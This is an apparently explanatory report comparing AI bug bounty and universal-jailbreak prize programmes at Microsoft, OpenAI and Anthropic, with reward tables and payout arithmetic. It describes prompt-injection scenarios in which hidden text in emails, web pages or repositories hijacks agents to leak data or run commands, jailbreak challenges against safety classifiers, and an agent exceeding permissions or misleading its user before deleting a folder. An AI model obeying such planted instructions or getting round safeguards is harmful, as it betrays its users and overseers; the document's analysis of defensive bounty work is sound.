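The 2026 contest had a separate reward table for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of the assistant that works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office software. The table applied from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and only to participants in the live event. They had to test with a work or school account, while the public Copilot programme requires a personal one.

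For the event, Microsoft set the AI rows at $8,000, the same as in the public programme, and code injection at $30,000. Unlike the public programme, the event paid nothing for moderate-severity flaws, which ruled out awards for several of the training data attacks described above. It also differed in listing ordinary information disclosure at only $8,000, so a researcher had nothing to gain from reporting a data-stealing prompt injection under that category.

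An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot could thus earn less than a comparable attack on consumer Copilot. If a hidden instruction in an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's files to an outsider, the maximum reward was $8,000 under both relevant rows of the table. A similar theft of someone's personal chats from consumer Copilot might earn $12,000. The event's rules also excluded flaws in agents that users had designed badly.

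### The $30,000 price in business software

On April 17, 2025, a month before the probable date of the Copilot cut, Microsoft added a separate category of AI awards to its bounty for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform. Companies use Dynamics 365 to manage sales, finance and customer service. Power Platform includes Copilot Studio, which they use to build their own AI agents. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft is paying out some huge rewards for spotting AI security issues*, the category covered the same three classes as the original Bing programme, and only flaws of critical or important severity qualified. Microsoft removed model manipulation from this category and from the Copilot programme on the same day.

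Awards for the other two classes differed from Copilot's new price. In March 2026, a high-quality report of a critical flaw in either class earned $30,000, a medium-quality one $20,000 and a low-quality one $12,000. Each amount is twice what Microsoft paid for the equivalent Bing report in 2023. The top award for a flaw rated important was $20,000, more than three times the Bing award.

These rows probably kept the prices from before the Copilot cut, but they may have been raised separately. Microsoft noted in the revision history on December 11, 2025 that it had "increased awards" in the Dynamics programme, without specifying which ones, and the AI rows could have been among them. In either case, Microsoft was offering $30,000 for these flaws in one programme long after it had settled on $8,000 in another.

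The table below shows the highest reward for a critical flaw in each programme. The Copilot and Dynamics rewards are from November 2026, and those for Microsoft 365 Copilot are from the event earlier that year.

| Vulnerability class | Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot event | Dynamics 365 and Power Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
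| Deserialization; code injection | $30,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Authentication issues | $20,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Cross-site scripting | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

The order of the classes reverses between the first column and the last. The Copilot programme pays nearly four times as much for code injection as for inference manipulation, while the Dynamics and Power Platform programme pays one and a half times as much for inference manipulation as for code injection. Both programmes use the same severity scale for AI flaws, so a different definition of "critical" does not explain the gap.

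Rewards for some disclosure flaws differ even more between the programs. A flaw that lets an attacker reconstruct confidential training records is normally rated important, which earns $4,000 in Copilot and $20,000 in the business products. A flaw that only reveals whether a confidential record was in the training data is rated moderate, which earns $1,000 in Copilot and nothing in Dynamics, where moderate flaws do not qualify.

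The gap widened again on September 14, 2026, when Microsoft changed the bonuses for attacks that cross from one tenant to another. A tenant is the separate area of a cloud service that holds one customer's users and data. A cross-tenant attack might use prompt injection to let someone at one company read another company's sales records. In March, Microsoft had listed a flat $20,000 for cross-tenant information disclosure. It now adds 100% to the reward for any critical cross-tenant flaw and 50% for an important one.

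For a critical AI-specific flaw with a complete report, the calculation is:

$30,000 + 100% = $60,000

This is also the maximum Microsoft advertises for the whole programme. A critical code injection flaw that crosses tenants earns $40,000, so only the AI rows reach $60,000. An AI-specific flaw rated important earns $30,000 with the 50% bonus, as much as the best-paid critical flaw in Copilot.

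## OpenAI's security and safety bounties

OpenAI runs two public bounties with very different rewards. Its security bounty, opened in April 2023, mainly covers conventional flaws and pays a base reward of up to $100,000. Its safety bounty, public since March 2026, pays up to $7,500 for AI-specific flaws, such as attacks that hijack an agent (a model that acts for its user, for example by browsing the web or sending email). OpenAI's staff can move a report from one programme to the other, which changes the reward available.

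### The security bounty at launch

OpenAI (2023) announced its first bounty on April 11, 2023, less than five months after it released ChatGPT. It offered $200 for low-severity flaws and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones. Bugcrowd, a HackerOne competitor, handled the reports and payments. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* that researchers found 14 flaws within 24 hours.

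OpenAI set its rewards using Bugcrowd's public severity scale, on which P1 is the most serious level. GBHackers, a security news site, listed the reward range for each level. The midpoints are calculated from those ranges.

| Severity | Reward range, 2023 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (critical) | $2,000 to $6,500 | $4,250 |
| P2 (high) | $1,000 to $2,000 | $1,500 |
| P3 (medium) | $500 to $1,000 | $750 |
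| P4 (low) | $200 to $500 | $350 |

The advertised maximum of $20,000 was outside all four ranges. An ordinary critical flaw earned a third of it at best.

The programme covered ChatGPT, including its login system, paid subscriptions and OpenAI's own plugins. The eligible flaws GBHackers listed were conventional ones, such as cross-site scripting and SQL injection. Researchers could also report exposed API keys, the credentials that let a program use OpenAI's models on a customer's account.

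OpenAI's bounty rules, as quoted by TechTarget, excluded payment for the content of prompts and responses unless it had "an additional directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service. The company asked researchers to report model safety issues through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted its explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." An engineer can fix a cross-site scripting flaw by changing a few lines of code and then check that the attack no longer works. To stop a model from giving a forbidden answer, its developer may have to retrain it, and a reworded question may still produce the same answer.

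Some prompt injections could have qualified for a bounty under the exception for security impact. For example, if a researcher's prompt had made ChatGPT reveal another customer's data, the leak could have counted as a security flaw. OpenAI would have based the reward on the leak's severity, since it had no separate reward for prompt injection.

### The $100,000 maximum of March 2025

On March 26, 2025, OpenAI raised the maximum reward fivefold, to $100,000. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), which announced the change, reserves that amount for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" but doesn't explain what makes a critical flaw exceptional. It also mentions no change to the rewards for other flaws, so a researcher who found an ordinary critical flaw had no reason to expect five times as much as before.

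OpenAI introduced temporary bonuses at the same time, each with its own eligible class of flaw, conditions and end date. The first bonuses lasted five weeks and covered a conventional class of flaw. Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000* reported that they applied to access control flaws of levels P1 to P3 and ran until April 30, 2025.

In the same announcement, OpenAI offered outsiders grants for work on AI-specific problems and invited proposals on making agents more resistant to attack and keeping models from exposing private training data. Over the previous two years, it had reviewed more than a thousand grant applications and funded 28 projects, and it said the programme had taught it about prompt injection. Unlike bounties, which pay for flaws already found, grants fund proposed research. In early 2025, they were a clearer route than bounties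 to OpenAI funding for work on prompt injection.

### Higher base rewards in November 2026

OpenAI announced on November 2, 2026 that it was improving the bounty, in a post about a new round of internal security testing with an outside firm, Cathedral. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the main changes. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in core products can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. These products include ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API Platform, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. Exceptional critical flaws can still earn a base reward of up to $100,000, and bonuses can raise that to $172,000.

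OpenAI's maximum reward for exceptional critical flaws rose to nearly $172,000 entirely through bonuses, as the base reward for those flaws had not changed since March 2025. Base rewards rose only for less exceptional flaws, which presumably make up nearly all the reports OpenAI accepts. News headlines gave the $172,000 figure, and *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) likewise described the change as an increase to nearly that amount for exceptional critical flaws.

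The old ranges give a rough idea of the new ones. If OpenAI was still using its 2023 ranges before the change, multiplying each midpoint by four would give:

- critical: $4,250 × 4 = $17,000
- high: $1,500 × 4 = $6,000
- medium: $750 × 4 = $3,000

A critical range with a midpoint of $17,000 and a top of $30,000 would start at $4,000. The true figures may differ by a fair amount, because OpenAI's "more than quadrupled" is an average over three levels and the company could have changed its ranges between 2023 and 2026. The $30,000 top fits the estimate, since it is 4.6 times the $6,500 of 2023.

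Before the change, OpenAI paid the security firm Parameter Labs $5,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read private chats, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. That amount also fits the old ranges. The Italian news site called OpenAI's earlier rewards rather low compared with its competitors' and gave a flaw that exposes users' messages as an example of one that could earn $100,000. Parameter Labs' flaw sounds similar but earned a twentieth as much. OpenAI may have had good reasons, such as how many people the flaw affected or how much a victim had to do, but the firm could not have predicted the amount from the published wording.

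Punto Informatico lists four severity levels for the new base rewards: medium, high, critical and exceptional. Neither this list nor Pogorelec's account of the increases includes low severity. OpenAI may have stopped paying for low-severity flaws or left the reward for them unchanged.

The new ranges also apply to reports that OpenAI had received but not yet paid for. For rewards from the 30 days before the announcement, the company pays the difference if the flaw would now earn more. For example, a researcher who had received $6,500 in mid-October for a critical ChatGPT flaw would receive another $13,500 if OpenAI now valued the flaw at $20,000. OpenAI counts the base reward and the loyalty bonus in this calculation, so researchers probably can't claim the new bonus for report quality on old reports.

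OpenAI raised these rewards in the same year that Google cut many of its Chrome rewards, after AI tools had increased the number of reports. OpenAI's engineers use the company's models to find flaws and test fixes, an operation it calls the Defense Factory. If those models already catch the easier flaws, the rest should be harder for outsiders to find, which would be a reason to pay more for each. The only reason OpenAI has given is that it wants to encourage independent researchers.

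### How one report reaches $172,000

OpenAI multiplies the base reward by up to three factors: report quality, loyalty (the researcher's record in the programme), and what Punto Informatico calls priority, which rewards flaws in recently released features.

The site reproduces an example from OpenAI that comes to $171,925. The flaw is an exceptional one in ChatGPT, with a base reward of $100,000. It is in a recent feature, which multiplies the reward by 1.30, and the report is of high quality, which multiplies it by 1.15. The researcher belongs to the loyalty tier called "31337" (a longer version of the hacker joke in Google's reward amounts). Punto Informatico doesn't give the factor for that tier, but it follows from the total:

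$171,925 ÷ ($100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15) = $171,925 ÷ $149,500 = 1.15

The full calculation is then:

- base reward for an exceptional critical flaw: $100,000
- after the factor for a recent feature: $100,000 × 1.30 = $130,000
- after the quality factor: $130,000 × 1.15 = $149,500
- after the loyalty factor: $149,500 × 1.15 = $171,925

OpenAI almost certainly multiplies the three percentages rather than adding them together. If it added them, the loyalty bonus would have to be 26.925% to produce the same total, and OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen that figure.

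The table below shows the highest base reward for an exceptional flaw and for an ordinary critical flaw in a core product, adjusted by these factors. The figures assume that the factors are the same for both and that newcomers get no loyalty bonus.

| Researcher, feature and report | Exceptional flaw | Ordinary critical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, older feature, basic report | $100,000 | $30,000 |
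| Newcomer, older feature, high-quality report | $115,000 | $34,500 |
| Top loyalty tier, older feature, high-quality report | $132,250 | $39,675 |
| Newcomer, recent feature, high-quality report | $149,500 | $44,850 |
| Top loyalty tier, recent feature, high-quality report | $171,925 | $51,577.50 |

An ordinary critical flaw with every bonus earns about half as much as an exceptional flaw with none, so OpenAI's decision on whether a flaw is exceptional affects the reward most. That decision also has the vaguest published criteria of any step in the process.

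Report quality affects rewards less at OpenAI than at Microsoft, where an incomplete report earns a tenth as much as a complete one. OpenAI pays a bonus for a reliable demonstration because it saves engineers work by isolating the bug and showing when an attacker could exploit it and with what effect. In the worked example, the bonus is 15%.

The largest of the three factors, an extra 30%, applies to recent features, which few people have had time to test. Intigriti advises the opposite, paying more for heavily tested products. The extra 30% indicates little about how dangerous a flaw is. A researcher may well find a flaw sooner in a week-old feature, but so may an attacker, which gives the company a reason to pay for speed.

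The loyalty programme has five tiers, and the bonus grows with each, so two people who send OpenAI identical reports can receive different amounts. GitHub's rewards depend much more on who the researcher is, because it has a separate table for invited researchers.

OpenAI also plans short campaigns, with their own bonus pools, for researchers who test newly launched features. The factor of 1.30 may be how OpenAI pays out those pools, or the pools may come on top of it. If they come on top, a researcher could earn more than $171,925 during a campaign, since that total in OpenAI's example includes no further bonus.

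### What the safety bounty pays for

OpenAI (2026) opened its public safety bounty on March 25, 2026, for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* dates the programme's start to July 2025, so OpenAI had probably run it privately for some months first. Bugcrowd hosts it too.

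The announcement lists these kinds of flaw:

| Category | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration | An attacker's text reliably takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information |
| Disallowed actions at scale | One of OpenAI's agents does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website, on a large scale |
| Other harmful agent actions | An agent does something else that could plausibly cause material harm |
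| Proprietary information | A model's output reveals confidential information related to its reasoning, or another flaw exposes OpenAI's confidential information |
| Account and platform integrity | Someone gets past controls on automated use, manipulates the signals that make an account look trustworthy, or evades a suspension or ban |

Third-party prompt injection is another name for indirect prompt injection. The category of other harmful agent actions also covers harm that an agent causes without any attacker's text. The forum post describes several cases from the programme's rules, including an agent that exceeds its intended permissions and one that takes an action the user has not properly understood or confirmed. For example, an agent might qualify if it deletes a folder after showing its user a misleading request for approval. Neither Google's matrix nor Microsoft's Copilot table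 has a row for this kind of failure, although some cases might fit other rows.

OpenAI's interest in information about its models' reasoning is partly commercial. Its reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and the company doesn't show users all of that text. Competitors could learn from the hidden text or train their own models on it. A leak would mainly harm OpenAI, as would a spammer's return after a ban, so the safety bounty also protects the company's business.

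SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* names some of the products that OpenAI wants researchers to test, including the Atlas browser, Codex, the agent Operator and the connectors that link ChatGPT to a user's other services. The programme also covers flaws in connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. Testing these connections may involve sending requests to another company's server, so OpenAI requires researchers to follow that company's terms.

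ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* lists the conditions every report must meet. The problem must lie in the design or implementation of a current product, and an attacker must be able to use it to cause material harm. There must also be clear steps OpenAI could take to address it. The company says it pays for bug fixes and can't reward "requests for general product improvements." Any victim account must be a test account belonging to the researcher.

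These conditions keep most of OpenAI's 2023 position. The company excluded model safety from its first bounty because it saw no discrete bugs there to fix. By 2026 it accepted that some AI-specific problems could be discrete and fixable, and began to pay for those. For example, OpenAI can stop an agent from opening links in untrusted emails without retraining the model to recognise every hostile sentence.

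General jailbreaks remain outside the programme. OpenAI's examples are prompts that make the model use rude language or produce information anyone could find with a search engine. The forum post quotes the programme's rules, in which OpenAI calls disallowed content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes." The post argues that OpenAI should accept such reports at least where the information is dangerous. OpenAI pays for some of them through private programmes that researchers must apply to join. Since July 2026 it has offered $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards (OpenAI, 2026), more than six times the highest reward in the public safety bounty. In the public programme, OpenAI may also reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

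### The 50% rule

OpenAI requires attacks that use third-party text for hijacking or data theft to work at least half the time. Neither Google's nor Microsoft's reward table sets a comparable number for prompt injection. OpenAI's announcement applies the threshold only to this category, but ITPro reports it as though it covered agent risks more broadly. Reports in the other categories must be consistently reproducible.

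To test an attack on an email agent, a researcher might open two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and send the victim an email with hidden instructions. They would then ask the victim's agent to summarise the inbox 20 times, using a fresh conversation each time, and record how often it follows the hidden instructions. If it follows them 12 times, the success rate is 60% and the report meets the threshold.

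Chance can affect the result when an attack's success rate is close to 50%. An attack that works 45% of the time has about a 41% chance of succeeding at least 10 times in 20 trials. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many trials a researcher should run. Its engineers may also get a different rate from the researcher's if the company has since updated the model.

The forum post calls the threshold far too high, because a serious flaw can do great damage even if it works only once. The arithmetic supports this objection for attacks that are cheap to repeat. Suppose that a hidden instruction works on 5% of attempts and an attacker emails it to 100 people who use the agent. The attacker can expect five victims. The chance of getting at least one is:

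1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

OpenAI's rule would exclude this attack, though few companies would regard it as harmless.

The rule does make reports easier to check. To test a fix, engineers run the attack again. If it used to succeed half the time, ten failures in a row would be strong evidence that the fix worked, because they would happen only about 0.1% of the time without one (0.5¹⁰). If it used to succeed only 5% of the time, ten failures in a row would happen 60% of the time even without a fix (0.95¹⁰), and engineers would need about 135 to be as confident. A company can automate these tests, so the extra work is a weaker excuse for a developer of AI agents than for a small firm, but someone still has to distinguish a rare success from a fluke in every report.

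OpenAI also seems to apply the rule less strictly than its announcement suggests. According to the forum post, the programme's rules allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result is still serious and the researcher can show that it was not due to chance. The 5% attack might qualify, but the researcher would need more trials to rule out chance, and OpenAI would decide whether the impact was high enough.

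### The $7,500 maximum

OpenAI's announcement of the safety bounty doesn't list reward amounts, and news reports give different maximums. SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $7,500, for a high-severity, consistently reproducible flaw submitted with clear steps to fix or limit it. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, gives the same figure for flaws in OpenAI's agents. Liora's *OpenAI safety bug bounty triggers AI security shift* puts the maximum at $20,000 and describes a $1 million programme.

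The evidence favours $7,500. SecurityWeek gives this figure in a passage about the programme's rules, along with the conditions for earning it. Liora's account does not match OpenAI's announcement well. It refers to four categories of vulnerability, including models that pursue harmful goals on their own, but the announcement has three headings and does not name that category or mention a $1 million budget. The $20,000 figure may come from the security bounty, which had that maximum until March 2025. The $100,000 figure, which also appears in coverage of the launch, is the security bounty's later maximum, as Quinn explains.

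According to the forum post, the lowest reward is $250, and recent payments had also averaged $250. OpenAI keeps the right to decide whether to pay and how much. The November 2026 increases applied to the security bounty, and neither Pogorelec nor Punto Informatico mentions any change to safety rewards.

OpenAI's maximum reward for a prompt injection that steals a user's private data is $7,500, slightly below the $8,000 that Microsoft lists for a critical prompt injection in Copilot and half the $15,000 base reward for sensitive data exfiltration in Google's flagship products. OpenAI's reward is the least certain of the three because the company publishes only the minimum and maximum of its range, not an amount for each category.

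### Which programme a report ends up in

Researchers choose which programme to send a report to, but OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage submissions and may move them between the programmes "depending on scope and ownership." A researcher who picks the wrong programme therefore shouldn't lose the reward, though the amount presumably depends on where the report ends up.

OpenAI explicitly assigns flaws that let users reach features, data or functions beyond their authorised permissions to the security bounty, which defines part of the boundary between the two bounties. The hypothetical examples below apply that rule and the safety bounty's list of categories.

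| Report | Likely programme | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent in the Atlas browser send a victim's emails to an attacker | Safety | $7,500 |
| A faulty permission check lets any ChatGPT user open a stranger's chats | Security | $30,000, or $100,000 if exceptional |
| A model's answer reveals confidential information about its reasoning | Safety | $7,500 |
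| A suspended user finds a reliable way around the suspension | Safety | $7,500 |
| A free user gains access to a paid feature | Security | Depends on severity |
| A prompt makes ChatGPT answer a forbidden question for the person who typed it | Neither | $0 |

In the first two cases, an attacker reads someone else's private messages, but the permission flaw earns at least four times as much as the agent hijacking if OpenAI pays the maximum in both programmes. Scale may explain part of the gap, since a faulty permission check could expose every user, while a hostile web page reaches only people whose agents visit it. But under the published categories, a hidden instruction in a web page is a safety report with a $7,500 limit even if it reaches millions of people.

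The result of an attack doesn't alone determine which bounty covers it. OpenAI's (2025) policy on assigning identification numbers to software flaws covers technical security vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of its systems, its software or data. An agent that forwards a victim's emails to a stranger has compromised the confidentiality of data, but OpenAI lists that attack in its safety bounty, apparently because the weakness lies in how the model responds to text. The policy wasn't written to set bounty prices, so it is only indirect evidence of how the two teams divide their work.

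If a report fits both of OpenAI's programmes, the reward may depend on which team takes responsibility for the fix. A transfer from security to safety could cut the maximum for a critical flaw from $30,000 to $7,500. The gap would be wider if the new bonus multipliers apply only to the security bounty, as the coverage suggests. Google had a similar problem with its abuse and security tables, and solved it in October 2025 by giving both to one panel that pays the highest reward available in either. OpenAI did not promise to do the same when it launched the safety bounty.

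Some attacks combine a safety flaw with a security flaw, and the way a researcher reports them can affect the reward. Suppose hidden instructions in a code repository make Codex run an attacker's command, and a mistake in OpenAI's access controls lets that command read other customers' files. The hijacking is a safety issue and may earn nothing if it works only 20% of the time. The access control mistake is a conventional security flaw that works every time. A researcher who can demonstrate it without the hijacking, using only their own test accounts, can submit a security report worth up to $30,000. If they describe the whole attack as a prompt injection, OpenAI's engineers have to separate the two flaws, and the researcher risks being paid at the safety rate for both.

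## Fixed prizes for universal jailbreaks at OpenAI and Anthropic

Most bounties exclude jailbreaks, but OpenAI and Anthropic run separate programmes that pay for one kind, the universal jailbreak. Each programme has a list of forbidden questions and, instead of a reward table, a top prize for getting a model to answer all of them. OpenAI has offered $50,000 since July 2026. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 and has published what it paid in two of its rounds.

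### Why the prize is fixed

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), most of whose authors work at Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field, so that the model reveals detailed, harmful information. The paper's main concern is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An untrained person trying to build such a weapon would need correct help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that unlocks a single answer would be of little use to them. If a process had ten equally difficult steps, even a jailbreak that gave full answers to 60% of questions would provide all ten answers only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰).

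Engineers can rate an ordinary software flaw with CVSS, but AI developers have no agreed scale for jailbreaks. This became a practical problem for Anthropic in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on its model Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but the controls lasted until June 30.

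Researchers and companies can disagree in the same way. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had examined another set of outputs that a researcher attributed to Fable 5. The company concluded that some hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

A fixed prize avoids most of this argument. The company judges severity once, in advance, when it decides which questions matter and how good the answers must be, so nobody has to rate the jailbreak afterwards.

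In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4 and could support a reward table. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne for reports of such jailbreaks in Fable 5, but announced no rewards for them.

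### OpenAI's biology bounty

In *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI invited applications for its first round on July 17, 2025. The challenge was to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. Researchers had to start from a clean chat, meaning a new conversation with no earlier messages. The first to succeed would earn $25,000. OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts.

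The second round, for GPT-5, had the same two prizes and the same number of questions. In *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI added the condition that the prompt must not set off its moderation system. Testing began on September 16, 2025.

OpenAI changed the challenge again for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt to get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Applications opened on April 23, 2026. Only jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex counted. The first success would still earn $25,000, but OpenAI no longer offered a set prize for using several prompts.

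Five questions should be easier to clear than ten, other things being equal. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance of success on each question, it would clear a set of ten 11% of the time and a set of five 33% of the time. The choice of questions may matter more than the number, though, because one very well-guarded question can decide whether anyone wins. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, more than 30 reports contained an adequate answer to the easiest question and only four contained one to the hardest.

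On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 round into a continuing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. The higher prize applied to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, though testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27. OpenAI said the programme would extend to later frontier models and that it would tell participants about changes in scope, so outsiders may not know which model is the current target.

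The July announcement also dropped the word "first" from the description of the prize. The full terms may still limit the prize to one winner per model, but a continuing programme would make more sense if it could also pay a second researcher with a different jailbreak.

OpenAI gave no reason for doubling the prize. The earlier amount may have attracted too few skilled people, or the safeguards may have become harder to defeat. The July announcement came after two complete rounds and most of a third, but it didn't mention a winner, the number of participants or any payments.

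### Anthropic's classifier bounties

Anthropic has used its bounties to test constitutional classifiers, AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not discuss.

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards that the company had not yet released. About 800 people applied. Anthropic used one of its models to score most applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. About 183 of them took an active part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

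Nobody found a valid universal jailbreak. Anthropic received 113 reports and analyzed 85 after removing duplicates and reports that did not apply. One report appeared to contain one, but it depended on a mistake in Anthropic's test setup. The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too strict for a commercial product.

Even so, Anthropic paid $95,000, because it scaled rewards by the number of questions answered. Almost $3,000 of that was for completing surveys about working hours. The remaining $92,000 or so averages about $1,080 for each of the 85 reports, which is 7% of the advertised maximum. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, not in the classifiers. The fixed condition removed disputes over severity, but Anthropic still had to decide what counted as an answer.

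Anthropic then opened an improved system to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions on chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) records 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. The true number may be higher, because 339 is also the number who passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who never passed it.

The challenge began without a prize. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two.

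Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks, from a team of two, to be universal. It called another borderline because the researcher had to change it substantially for some questions. The other two did not meet its criteria. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes those two entries as using several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and added $25,000 for the entrants who had cleared every question but won neither, bringing the total to $55,000.

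In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an invitation-only round offering up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of an unreleased system protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The round ended on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports the results of four bounty campaigns with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The first two are probably the May round and its successor, since the models match. Each campaign had eight questions. A jailbreak that answered more than five counted as high-risk, and the last column shows how many jailbreaks answered all eight.

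| System tested | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | All eight answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

A system can have a universal jailbreak even if nobody wins the bounty. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that nobody had found one for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

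For the last two campaigns, Anthropic raised the maximum to $35,000 and reduced rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions. It also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each especially detailed answer. If the multipliers compound, eight such answers would raise the reward by 48% (1.05⁸ = 1.48). Cunningham and colleagues don't give the number of participants or the total paid in any of the four campaigns.

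Anthropic announced no new cash prize for universal jailbreaks alongside its 2026 severity scale. On June 30, it said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

### Terms of entry and secrecy

The table shows the main terms of each programme. "NDA" stands for non-disclosure agreement, a contract that binds the researcher to secrecy.

| Programme | Top prize | Winning condition | Partial awards | Access | Disclosure |
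|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | $25,000 | First to clear ten questions with one prompt | $10,000 for several prompts; others at OpenAI's discretion | Application or invitation | NDA |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | $25,000 | As above, without setting off moderation | As above | Application or invitation | NDA |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000, later $50,000 | First to clear five questions with one prompt, without setting off moderation | At OpenAI's discretion | Application or invitation | NDA |
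| OpenAI, continuing programme, July 2026 | $50,000 | Universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge | At OpenAI's discretion | Application | NDA |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | $15,000 | Ten questions | Scaled by questions answered | Application or invitation | None announced |
| Anthropic, public challenge, February 2025 | $20,000 | First to clear eight questions with a universal jailbreak | $10,000 for first to clear all eight by any method | Open to all | Responsible disclosure policy |
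| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Verified universal jailbreak | Scaled by questions answered | Application or invitation | None announced |
| Anthropic, later 2025 campaigns | Up to $35,000 | Eight questions | Scaled, with less for narrower jailbreaks | Application or invitation | Terms on data storage and use |

The two companies also define "universal" differently. OpenAI's original rules require the same prompt to work on every question. Anthropic's definition covers a method, which may be automated, so a researcher can presumably adapt the wording a little. The main difficulty in judging the public challenge was deciding how much adaptation to allow.

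OpenAI's original terms put all prompts, model responses, findings and communications under the NDA. Secrecy about the prompts is easy to justify, since a working jailbreak could help someone seeking a biological weapon, but the terms also cover unsuccessful work and correspondence about awards. A researcher whose jailbreak works on only four of the five questions has no guaranteed payment and can't publish the result to build a reputation. Other researchers can't learn from it what OpenAI considers a partial win or how much it pays for one.

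The secrecy also makes it harder to assess a prize that only the first successful entrant can win. OpenAI admitted people to the GPT-5.5 round on a rolling basis over two months, so late entrants competed with people who had already had weeks to work. Unless OpenAI told them, they could not have known whether someone had already won.

### What a single prize is worth to a researcher

A researcher's expected pay is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. Suppose that 100 equally skilled researchers each spend 40 hours on a $25,000 prize that only the first can win, with no partial awards. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that at least one of them succeeds. Each researcher can expect:

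$25,000 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = $125

That is about $3 an hour. A $50,000 prize would raise each researcher's expected pay to $250, or about $6 an hour, if it attracted no more competitors. If it attracted another 100 researchers with the same independent chance of success, the chance that someone wins would rise to 75%, but each researcher's expected pay would fall to $187.50.

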